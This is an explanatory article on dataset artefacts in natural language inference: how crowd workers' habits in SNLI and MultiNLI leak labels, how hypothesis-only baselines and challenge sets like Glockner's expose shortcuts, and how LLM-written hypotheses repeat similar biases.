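# Spurious correlations and dataset artefacts: why language models rely on unintuitive cues, and what this means for reading explanations

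## What are natural language inference and dataset artefacts?

Natural language inference, or NLI, is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the example of "The judge was paid by the actor" followed by "The actor paid the judge". A language model that answers that the second sentence follows from the first is right, but it may be right for a bad reason. Every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, so a model can reach the correct answer with the rule "if all the words are there, it follows", which ignores who paid whom. If the first sentence is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule gives the same answer, which is now wrong.

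Rules like this matter because ordinary tests often miss them. The people who build a dataset unintentionally leave patterns in it, and the same patterns appear in both the training and test examples. Researchers call these patterns dataset artefacts. They also make a model's behaviour hard to explain. Someone who asks why the model output "it follows" expects an answer about actors, judges and payment, but the true answer may be that the words matched.

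### The task and its three labels

The given sentence is the premise, and the sentence to judge against it is the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise makes the hypothesis true, contradiction if it makes the hypothesis false, and neutral if it does neither. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a premise in which Bob is in his room and cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning. "Bob is awake" is an entailment and "It is sunny outside" is a contradiction. "Bob is afraid of storms" would be neutral, because it is plausible but the premise doesn't settle it.

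Entailment in this sense is weaker than proof in logic. A hypothesis counts as entailed if an ordinary reader, using their knowledge of the world, would take it as definitely true given the premise. In one pair from the best-known NLI dataset, the premise describes a racing driver leaping from a burning car, and the hypothesis is that the driver is escaping danger. The pair is labelled as entailment, although it is logically possible that the driver is leaping into greater danger.

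Researchers ran shared competitions on this task from the mid-2000s, before it was called NLI, under the name "recognising textual entailment" (RTE). The task attracted them because answering well seems to require an understanding of word meanings, grammar and quantities, as well as common sense. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg even wrote in 2017 that solving NLI perfectly would take human-level understanding of language. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, quote that remark and then propose a much more modest condition, that an interesting inference should depend on both sentences. A model given only the hypothesis has nothing to infer from, but it can use background knowledge about the world, or merely about the habits of the people who wrote the dataset.

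### How SNLI and MultiNLI came about

The RTE competitions offered fewer than a thousand examples each, far too few to train a neural network. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) addressed this shortage with the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 sentence pairs. The premises are captions from Flickr30k, an existing collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. The researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to write the hypotheses.

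About 2,500 workers took part. They saw each caption without its photo and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. In the instructions' example, the caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and a worker could write "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction). Because workers wrote one sentence of each kind for every caption, the three labels are almost equally common, and random guessing gets about a third of the answers right.

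This procedure asks people to make up sentences to order, and the shortcuts they took left artefacts in SNLI. For example, a worker who needs a false caption quickly can use the word "nobody" or write that everyone is asleep.

Bowman and colleagues checked the labels for about a tenth of the pairs. Four more workers labelled each pair without seeing the original label, and the final or "gold" label was whichever one at least three of the five people had chosen. Only about 2% of these pairs had no such majority, and all five people agreed on 58%. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs, as one might expect, since neutral means the hypothesis might be true. In one example, the premise described a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella, and the hypothesis described a happy woman in a fairy costume. Three people chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

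Captions describe visible scenes in short, simple sentences. They seldom cover past events, beliefs or obligations. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, therefore built MultiNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs with premises from ten kinds of English, including telephone calls, government documents, travel guides, fiction and the report of the 9/11 Commission. A typical neutral pair is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". Workers again saw one sentence and wrote three, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. The wording of the instructions varied by genre.

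Only five of MultiNLI's ten genres appear in its training set. The "matched" test set uses those five, and the "mismatched" test set uses the other five, so researchers can see how a model handles kinds of text it wasn't trained on.

### The same-event assumption

Some labels in these datasets look wrong until one knows the convention behind them. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) pairs "The man is holding a saxophone" with "The man is holding an electric guitar" and labels the pair a contradiction. Without the convention, both sentences could be true, because they could describe different men, or one man holding both instruments.

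Two assumptions close these gaps. The first is that both sentences describe the same event, so that "the man" is the same man at the same moment. The second is that the premise mentions whatever is most prominent in the scene, so readers take any prominent object that the caption leaves out, such as a guitar, to be absent from the picture. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, calls this second assumption a local closed-world assumption.

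Bowman and colleagues adopted the same-event reading knowing that either choice has odd results. Suppose one sentence says that a boat sank in the Pacific, and the other says that a boat sank in the Atlantic. If the sentences may describe different boats, the pair is neutral, and by the same reasoning almost nothing except sweeping general claims can produce a contradiction. If they must describe the same event, the pair is a contradiction, but so is the absurd pairing of a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court with "I had a sandwich for lunch today". SNLI mostly avoids the absurd cases because a worker writing another caption for the same picture has no reason to mention an unrelated lunch.

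The older RTE datasets did not make this assumption. Glockner and colleagues point out that "The president visited Alabama" and "The president visited Mississippi" contradict each other under SNLI's convention but are neutral under the older one. The "correct" label therefore depends partly on the dataset's convention, which a model trained on SNLI can learn from half a million examples. If a person or model that hasn't learned this convention answers "neutral" to the saxophone pair, that is a defensible reading of the sentences.

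### Why an ordinary test set misses a shortcut

Models are usually tested on data set aside before training. SNLI keeps 10,000 pairs for testing and another 10,000 for use during development, and no caption appears in more than one part, so a model cannot pass by remembering captions. But the captions all come from one collection, and one crowd wrote all the hypotheses under the same instructions, so any habits the crowd had appear in both the training and test data.

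*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a toy problem. A small neural network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Any of at least three rules would classify these pictures perfectly, based on shape, number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three rules also work on new pictures with the same arrangement, so a perfect score on those doesn't show which one the network learned. Only pictures that break the arrangement can show this. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, their network did no better than guessing, because it had learned to go by position.

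A little notation makes the point general. Call the intended rule *f* and the rule that the model has actually learned *r*, and let *B* be the set of inputs on which the two give different answers. If *f* is always right, then *r* is wrong exactly on *B*, and its accuracy on a test is

accuracy(*r*) = 1 − (share of the test that falls in *B*).

Suppose that *B* makes up 2% of the data. The wrong rule then scores 98% on any test set that resembles the training set, and the missing two points are easy to mistake for ordinary errors, since no real model is perfect. On a test set containing only inputs from *B*, the same rule scores zero.

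Testing a model on new genres of text does not necessarily reveal that it relies on artefacts. MultiNLI's mismatched test set covers different genres from the training set, but it was collected in the same way. McCoy and colleagues found few pairs in MultiNLI that go against the word-matching rule. They conjecture that such pairs are rare because crowd workers wrote the hypotheses, and that they would be rare in any genre. If they are right, a model that relies on the rule will do about as well on travel guides as on telephone calls.

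### Artefact, cue, shortcut, breaking test

The terms "spurious correlation", "artefact" and "shortcut" are often used interchangeably. *UNMASK* (2026), on finding shortcuts in text classifiers, discusses word matching and negation in NLI as spurious correlations, then uses "artifacts" and "shortcut learning" within a few sentences. It is useful to distinguish these terms because they refer to different things.

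An artefact is a pattern in a dataset that comes from how people made the data and that predicts the label. It is there whether or not any model uses it. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traces such patterns to the way the task was presented to the workers, and stresses that each pair can be correct even though the collection as a whole contains too many of certain kinds of sentence. For example, "The pets are sitting on a couch" does contradict a caption about dogs running through a field, and it is a problem only when thousands of other contradictions resemble it.

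A cue is any feature of the input that a model uses, whether or not it was intended to. The word has a history in the study of animals. Geirhos and colleagues retell a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by fine differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision, until it turned out that they were smelling the paint. A cue need not be an artefact. Cows usually do stand on grass, so a model that recognises cows by the grass has learned a real regularity, but it will still fail on a cow at the beach.

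A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue, works on data like the training data and fails when the data change. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which a shortcut must agree with the intended rule on every training input and be shorter to write down. This definition suits formal proofs and highlights the simplicity that makes shortcuts attractive, but it is too strict for collections of ordinary sentences, which nearly always contain a few counterexamples to the shortcut. The broader term "spurious correlation" covers links between a feature and a label that hold in the data but are not part of what makes the label correct, though where to draw that line is disputed.

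A breaking test, or challenge set, is a test set of examples chosen because a suspected weakness or shortcut would give wrong answers on them. In the notation above, its builders look for members of *B*. Glockner and colleagues made such examples by replacing a single word in premises from SNLI's training set. McCoy and colleagues used sentence templates to generate hypotheses that reuse the premise's words but do not follow from it. Geirhos and colleagues sensibly require that the examples have a clear right answer. White noise, for instance, differs from an image classifier's training data but has no correct label.

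### The kinds of model

NLI systems have changed a great deal since 2015, and they differ in what information they can use from a sentence. Word vectors, such as those in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), represent each word as a list of numbers. Words from similar contexts get similar lists, but the lists carry no information about word order. Decomposable Attention, the model of Parikh and colleagues, starts from word vectors, aligns the words of the premise with related words in the hypothesis, and adds up the comparisons. Its basic version ignores word order. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2016) introduced ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model), which reads each sentence word by word in both directions before aligning words across the two.

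BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is typical of a generation of models that are pre-trained on unlabelled text by filling in hidden words, then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller, specific dataset such as MultiNLI. Large language models, which power today's chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text, and users can ask them NLI questions in plain English without fine-tuning them on NLI data. The older datasets are still used to test these models. *Lost in Inference* (2024), which examines what NLI can still reveal about large language models, includes the development sets of both SNLI and MultiNLI in its test material.

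## How do artefacts get into a dataset, and how are they found?

The workers who wrote hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI fell into habits. In one SNLI pair that Gururangan and colleagues reproduce, the premise describes an older man in a red cap painting the Golden Gate Bridge, and the hypothesis is "Nobody wears a cap". The pair is correctly labelled a contradiction, but across SNLI, hypotheses containing "nobody" are almost always contradictions.

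Researchers look for artefacts mainly by training a model on only part of the input and checking whether it can still predict the label. Such a model is called a partial-input baseline. In NLI, researchers usually give it only the hypothesis. If it scores well above chance, the hypotheses contain cues to their labels.

### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues ran this test with fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. Trained only on hypotheses and labels, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched test set and 52.3% on the mismatched one, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Two other classifiers gave similar results, so the leak is not specific to fastText.

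These scores include lucky guesses. Suppose that a share *s* of the hypotheses completely reveal their label, and that the classifier guesses on the rest and gets a third of them right. A score of 67% then means *s* + (1 − *s*)/3 = 0.67, so *s* is about 50%. The same calculation for matched MultiNLI gives about 30%. These estimates are rough because a hypothesis can also partly reveal its label, but they show the size of the problem better than the raw scores do.

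### Measuring which words give the label away

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

In an invented dataset of 30,000 hypotheses, 10,000 per label, the word "asleep" occurs in 300 hypotheses, of which 240 are contradictions. Then p(word, class) is 240/30,000 = 0.008, p(word) is 0.01 and p(class) is 1/3. Dividing p(word, class) by the product of p(word) and p(class) gives 0.008/0.00333 = 2.4, so "asleep" appears among contradictions 2.4 times as often as chance would predict. The PMI is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, about 1.26. A PMI of zero would mean no link between the word and the class, and a negative PMI would mean that the word is rarer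 in that class than expected.

Raw PMI overrates rare words. If "zither" occurs once in the invented dataset, in a contradiction, its fraction is 3 and its PMI is 1.58, which ranks it above "asleep" based on one sentence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count of a word with a class. "Zither" now has counts of 101, 100 and 100, and its PMI drops to about 0.01. "Asleep" now has 340 out of 600 and keeps a PMI of about 0.77. With this much smoothing, only words that are both common and strongly tied to one label stay at the top of the list.

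Other researchers rank words differently. Poliak and colleagues used the simpler share p(label | word), which is 0.8 for "asleep" in the invented dataset, and sorted the words above a threshold by frequency. Román Jaimes multiplied the strength of the link between a word and a label by the word's frequency. This put "in the" at the top of SNLI's list for contradiction, although only 42% of the hypotheses with that phrase are contradictions. Replacing the frequency with its logarithm moved "nobody is" up the list, a phrase that occurs 1,784 times in contradictions and never with another label. These rankings depend on the formula. A proper significance test for single words came later.

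### What the workers did

Most of the words on these lists point back to a quick way of writing a sentence.

To write an entailed sentence, a worker could make the caption vaguer, since a vaguer sentence can hardly be false if the caption is true. For example, "Some men and boys are playing frisbee in a grassy area" became "People play frisbee outdoors". Workers also replaced dogs with animals, guitars with instruments and exact numbers with approximate ones. As a result, "outdoors", "animal", "instrument" and "least" (from "at least") are among the words most strongly tied to entailment in SNLI.

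To write a neutral sentence, a worker must add something plausible that the caption neither confirms nor rules out. The easy way is to add a reason, a purpose or a descriptive word. Given a caption about a group of excited female athletes huddled together, one worker wrote that they were huddled together because they were working together. Another described a train as a black Amtrak train. As a result, words such as "because", "tall", "sad", "first" and "favorite" came to predict the neutral label.

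To write contradictions, many workers negated the caption, which is where "nobody", "no" and "never" come from. Others wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any caption because people in photographs are usually doing something else. "Naked" likewise contradicts any description of clothes. "Cat" is on the list because the photographs include many dogs and workers swapped the animals. For example, "Three dogs racing on racetrack" became "Three cats race on a track".

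Length is also a cue. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, counting punctuation, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and a similar share of those with five or fewer are entailed. Neutral hypotheses get longer when annotators add a purpose, and entailed ones get shorter when annotators delete words from the caption. Gururangan and colleagues found direct evidence of deletion. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A hypothesis-only model isn't given the premise, so it can't detect this overlap and can use only the shorter length that results from deletion.

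Some of the workers' habits probably came from the instructions. SNLI's example caption described two dogs running through a field. The sample entailment, "There are animals outdoors", leaves out the number of dogs and uses two of the words that became the strongest signs of entailment. The sample neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues saw the same patterns in the workers' sentences and inferred that the example had primed the workers, but they did not test this.

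Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, came closer to testing whether the examples in instructions prime the workers who write a dataset. They studied 14 other language benchmarks, mostly for question answering. On average, about 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one word pattern, and so did about 61% of the items workers wrote. In MC-TACO, a dataset on common sense about time, every instruction example about duration used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions collected, although workers could have written "for how much time". Parmar and colleagues also compared questions written with and without examples in the instructions, for MC-TACO and one other dataset. The dominant pattern was much rarer without the examples, which is stronger evidence of priming than a resemblance between the instructions and the data.

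### Ten datasets

Poliak and colleagues tested whether the leak was limited to SNLI and MultiNLI. They trained a neural sentence encoder on the hypotheses alone from ten datasets, which were built in different ways, and compared its accuracy with that of always choosing the most common label. The accuracies below are percentages on the test sets, except for MultiNLI, where they are from the matched development set.

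| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them from captions | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them from varied texts | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Templates about participants in an event | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers turned into statements | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Automatic generation from existing sentences | 62.6 | 57.3 |
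| FN+ | Premises with a word replaced by a supposed paraphrase | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| ADD-1 | Premises with an adjective added or removed | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | Rule-made variants of existing sentences | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| MPE | Simplified captions | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| DPR | Premises with a pronoun replaced by a noun | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The hypothesis-only model beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Its largest relative gains were on SNLI, where it doubled the baseline's accuracy, and MultiNLI, where it beat the baseline by more than half. These were the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written specifically for them. On SPR, the model also beat the best published result for models given both sentences, which was 80.6%.

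Artefacts arise for different reasons in different datasets. In FN+, bad grammar hinted at the label. Replacing a word with a poor paraphrase can produce an ungrammatical hypothesis, such as "That is the way the system creations", and ungrammatical hypotheses are usually not entailed. Poliak and colleagues read samples of the model's answers and found that 88% of the hypotheses it correctly labelled entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled not entailed.

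In SPR, the model seems to have used knowledge of the world. Some items, for instance, concern whether a participant in an event was sentient. "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false whatever the premise, and the model got both right. People would answer the same way, so it is odd to call this cheating, but such items are useless for testing whether a model can infer one sentence from another. A high hypothesis-only score can therefore come from an accident of the data or from a true regularity, and one has to read the sentences to find out which.

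### Easy and Hard examples

A leak in the dataset matters most if models with both sentences make use of it. To examine this, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set by the answers of their hypothesis-only classifier. The examples that it got right they called Easy, and those it got wrong Hard. They then trained three strong models of the time on complete pairs: Decomposable Attention, ESIM and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN). The accuracies, in per cent, were:

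| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artefacts, noting that most of their success comes from the Easy examples. But two thirds of SNLI's test set is Easy, so a model that ignored artefacts entirely would also get most of its right answers from Easy examples. The gap of about 20 points between the Easy and Hard columns is better evidence, although pairs with wrong or doubtful labels tend to end up in the Hard set, where they lower any model's score. A model that used exactly the same cues as the hypothesis-only classifier, and nothing else, would score zero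 on Hard examples. DIIN got 72.7% of them right, so it was using the premise a good deal.

Pre-trained models later narrowed the gap. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT on the same Hard examples from SNLI and got 80.3%, against 90.5% on the full test set. RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pre-trained successor to BERT, reached 82.7% on the Hard examples and 91.7% on the full set.

Liu and colleagues also built a harder split. They searched SNLI's hypotheses for phrases, including phrases with gaps, that occur mostly with one label. Hypotheses containing "tall human", for example, are labelled neutral 99.7% of the time. They then collected test pairs in which every such phrase is associated with a wrong label. In one pair, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm through a toilet seat, and the hypothesis calls him a gentleman with "no chest hair" who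 "wrangles his way" through it. "No" is associated with contradiction and "his way" with neutral, but the correct label is entailment. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on these pairs, against 98.9% on pairs where every phrase was associated with the correct label.

Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the Easy examples from the training data to remove artefacts can create new ones.

### Does a full model ignore the premise?

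A hypothesis-only model's success shows that a model could do well without the premise, but a model trained on both sentences may still use the premise.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited premises to test whether models ignore them. They chose SNLI test pairs that simple models could label correctly, mostly from the hypothesis alone, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one pair, the original premise is that a little girl walks an ox through a lush green field, and the hypothesis is that she rides it in a desert. The new premise puts her on the ox in the middle of the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and be wrong every time.

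RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI pairs, gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible label changes, but in only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. Each figure is rough because it is based on 50 edited pairs. The average is about 73%, well below the model's 91% on the normal test set but far above what a model that couldn't see the premise could get. The title's "they don't" is too strong for these results, since the model plainly used the premise, although it missed about a quarter of the changes.

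*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape et al., 2023) describes a test that needs no hand editing. It takes pairs that a model has labelled entailment or contradiction and replaces each premise with a random one from another pair. The two sentences are then almost certainly unrelated, so the answer should change to neutral. Models fine-tuned on MultiNLI changed their answer in only 47% to 82% of cases, compared with 97% to 100% for models fine-tuned on RTE data.

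Elazar and colleagues tested ten datasets, for NLI and other tasks, and found that the partial-input score was a poor guide to whether models given the full input used all of it. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, a model given only part of the input scored 98.5%, yet models given the full input almost always reacted when the researchers swapped part of it. When the partial-input score was low, the full-input models nearly always used both parts.

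A model that only matches words will pass the swapping test, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. The test also does not work on SNLI, where the researchers checked swapped pairs by hand and found that only about 70% were neutral. SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event, so two unrelated captions about "a man" contradict each other.

### Why a failed baseline does not clear a dataset

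A dataset can contain artefacts even when a hypothesis-only model does no better than guessing. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two absurd datasets to show why.

One artificial dataset contains three copies of every SNLI hypothesis, each with a different label, and replaces the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can do no better than chance, because the same sentence appears under all three labels. A model that also receives the premise can get the label directly from it without learning anything about inference.

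A premise-only model would expose that trick, so in the other dataset Feng and colleagues hid the label in a pair of code words. They started each premise with A, C or E, and each hypothesis with B, D or F. If the premise has A, then B in the hypothesis means entailment, D means neutral and F means contradiction. If the premise has C, then B means contradiction, D means entailment and F means neutral. With E, the meanings change again. Each code word appears equally often with all three labels, so neither code word reveals the label without the other.

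Real datasets don't contain code words, but Feng and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in SNLI. Their hypothesis-only BERT model scored 70.1%. They then added a single word from the premise, its last noun, and accuracy rose to 74.6%. That gain of 4.5 points is about 15% of the 29.9% of examples that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong, and which the usual method would therefore have certified as hard. (They made this split with their own model, so it differs a little from that of Gururangan and colleagues.)

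One of the recovered examples has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the single premise word "camera". Few people would see a contradiction between them, but captions that end in "camera" tend to describe people smiling at one, and the nearest training examples included smiling children paired with hypotheses about crying. In another recovered example, the word is "train", from "toy train", and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. A toy train is fair evidence for that, so some of the 15% may be reasonable inferences. The hidden artefact therefore exists, but its size is uncertain.

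Dataset builders still draw the inference that Feng and colleagues warned against. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a hypothesis-only check on two 27-billion-parameter language models. Their F1 scores, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, were between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. *SEA-NLI* takes this as a sign that the dataset is robust against simple artefacts and requires reasoning over both sentences. The scores don't support the second claim, because artefacts may lie in the combination of the two sentences. They support the first only if the models had trained on the dataset's hypotheses and labels, since a model can't exploit a pattern it has had no chance to learn. A chatbot asked to judge a hypothesis with no premise might sensibly answer "neutral" nearly every time. If the three labels were equally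 common, its average F1 would then be about 17%, however many artefacts the dataset contained.

### When language models write the hypotheses

SNLI's sentences have not changed since 2015, so its hypotheses still leak information about the labels. In 2025, Román Jaimes tested ELECTRA-Small, a compact pre-trained model, which scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with the hypothesis alone. Researchers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write new data.

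Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, tested this by remaking part of SNLI. They gave the original workers' instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023, and had each write hypotheses for about a third of the training captions. Then they trained hypothesis-only BERT models on the results. BERT reached 72% accuracy on the human-written hypotheses. It reached 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's, according to the fuller figures in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024).

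The difference comes from GPT-4's repetitive sentences, not from careless labels. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI. However, "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's roughly 44,500 contradictions. Human workers reused "sleeping" in a similar way, but it occurs only 1,747 times in a human-written sample of the same size. As a result, a simple classifier limited to ten words got over 60% accuracy on each machine-written dataset, while on SNLI it barely did better than always guessing the most common label.

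The models also used many of the same strategies as people. They wrote "person" and "outdoors" for entailments, and added friends, couples and people having fun for neutral sentences. A hypothesis-only BERT model trained on the human-written SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI. The models may have seen SNLI in training, but their hypotheses don't seem to be copied from it. They shared few words with the human-written ones for the same captions, and a reading of thousands of examples found different content rather than paraphrases.

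Priming appears again. The example entailment in the instructions begins with "There", and that word became a strong sign of entailment for both GPT-4 and Mistral. "Someone" and "catch", two of the words that signal neutral for Llama, also come from the prompt.

Proebsting and Poliak used one prompt and no filtering, so their figures describe the models' raw output, and varied prompts might well reduce the repetition. The set-up also made repetition likely. A single model generated each machine-written dataset, whereas about 2,500 people with different habits wrote SNLI. SNLI's instructions also advised workers not to reuse the same sentence. A model cannot follow that advice when it receives each caption in a separate prompt, because it has no access to the sentences it produced for earlier captions.

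## What did the Glockner test do to inference systems, and what did it find?

Glockner and colleagues tested whether inference systems could handle the meanings of everyday words, using sentence pairs that people find easier than SNLI's own. The test looks for inferences a model is unable to make, which a partial-input baseline can't identify because it only detects whether a hypothesis leaks its label.

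Older inference systems relied on databases of word relations, above all WordNet, in which people have recorded, for example, that a poodle is a kind of dog. Most neural models trained on SNLI used no such database and still scored well. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (2017) introduced an exception, KIM (Knowledge-based Inference Model), which added WordNet's relations to ESIM. This raised the score on SNLI's test set by less than a point. Neural models may not have needed a database, or they may have learned the same facts from half a million training pairs, or the test set may seldom have required those facts.

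### Changing one word

Glockner and colleagues took each premise from SNLI's training set, so the models had already seen it. They made each hypothesis by copying the premise and replacing one word, or sometimes a short phrase such as "electric guitar", then adjusting articles and prepositions where necessary.

For an entailment, the new word was a synonym or a hypernym (a more general term), such as "instrument" for "guitar". For a contradiction, it was an antonym or a mutually exclusive member of the same group, such as "blue" for "red". Glockner and colleagues did not try to write neutral pairs, but a few arose by accident, as when "A couple drinking wine" became "A couple drinking champagne". The premise doesn't settle whether the wine is champagne.

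Most of the replacement words came from English-learning websites, which list vocabulary by topic. For countries and nationalities, the researchers paired geographically or culturally close places, such as Japan with China and Argentina with Spain. Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training set, in anywhere from one example ("Portugal") to 248,051 ("man"), with a median of about 150. All the words also had pre-trained word vectors. A model therefore couldn't fail because a word was new to it, although its training data might not have included an example with that word in one sentence and the word it replaced in the other.

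Automatic replacement produces some nonsense. For example, replacing "Jordan" with "Syria" in a sentence about the basketball player gives "Michael Syria". To catch such cases, Glockner and colleagues checked how often each new two-word sequence occurred in Wikipedia, and discarded any sentence with a sequence that occurred fewer than ten times.

Three crowd workers then judged whether the sentences in each remaining pair described the same event, whether the second sentence added information, and whether it was incorrect or ungrammatical. A pair was removed if even one worker objected to the grammar. A worker's answers counted as contradiction if the events differed. If the events were the same, they counted as neutral when the second sentence added information and as entailment when it did not. The final label was decided by majority.

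This left 8,193 pairs. Glockner and colleagues estimated that people would get 94.1% of them right, compared with 87.7% on SNLI. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is lower for the new pairs (0.61) than for SNLI (0.67), but it discounts the agreement expected by chance, which is high for the new pairs because most of them have the same label. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that two workers gave the same answer about 91% of the time on the new pairs and 78% of the time on SNLI.

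### How far the scores fell

Glockner and colleagues tested three neural models that used no database: Decomposable Attention, ESIM and the Residual-Stacked-Encoder. The Residual-Stacked-Encoder turns each sentence into its own list of numbers and compares only those lists, without aligning words. The table gives accuracy in per cent after training on SNLI, and the last column shows the effect of adding MultiNLI to the training data.

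| System | SNLI test | New test | Change | New test, with MultiNLI added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 | −32.8 | 65.8 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 | −22.3 | 74.9 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 | −23.8 | 68.2 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 | −5.1 | – |
| WordNet lookup | – | 85.8 | – | – |

The WordNet lookup is a simple, untrained rule that chooses a label by checking how WordNet relates the original word to its replacement. If the replacement is a synonym or more general, the label is "entailment". If it is more specific, the label is "neutral". If the two words are antonyms or close relatives under the same heading, the label is "contradiction". The rule ignores the rest of the sentence. It has an advantage over a neural model because it is given the two words that differ, while the model has to find them. In their conference slides, Glockner and colleagues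 present the lookup's score of 85.8% as a sanity check that the test requires little beyond knowledge of words.

The study's text gives drops of 11 to 33 points for the neural models without WordNet, but its results table includes a drop of 36. The model with that drop was Decomposable Attention trained on SNLI plus SciTail, a set of about 27,000 pairs from science exams. The stated range is correct without the SciTail runs.

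Adding MultiNLI raised the models' scores by 6 to 14 points, but adding SciTail made little difference to any of them. Glockner and colleagues suggest that SciTail was too different from SNLI to help. SciTail also contains only entailments and neutral pairs, with no contradictions, so a model could not have learned from it that two words exclude each other.

The drop also occurred in models other than these three. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) reports scores of 65.1% and 65.6% for two more models that encode each sentence separately, level with ESIM.

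### Which words caused the errors

The overall scores hide large differences between kinds of word. These are some of the 14 categories, with accuracy in per cent:

| Category and example | Pairs | Decomposable Attention | ESIM | Residual-Stacked-Encoder | WordNet lookup | KIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms (happy, joyful) | 894 | 97.5 | 99.7 | 86.1 | 70.5 | 92.1 |
| Colours (red, blue) | 699 | 85.0 | 96.1 | 87.0 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
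| Nationalities (Greek, Italian) | 755 | 37.5 | 35.9 | 70.9 | 78.5 | 73.5 |
| Countries (Mexico, Peru) | 613 | 15.2 | 25.4 | 66.2 | 100.0 | 70.8 |
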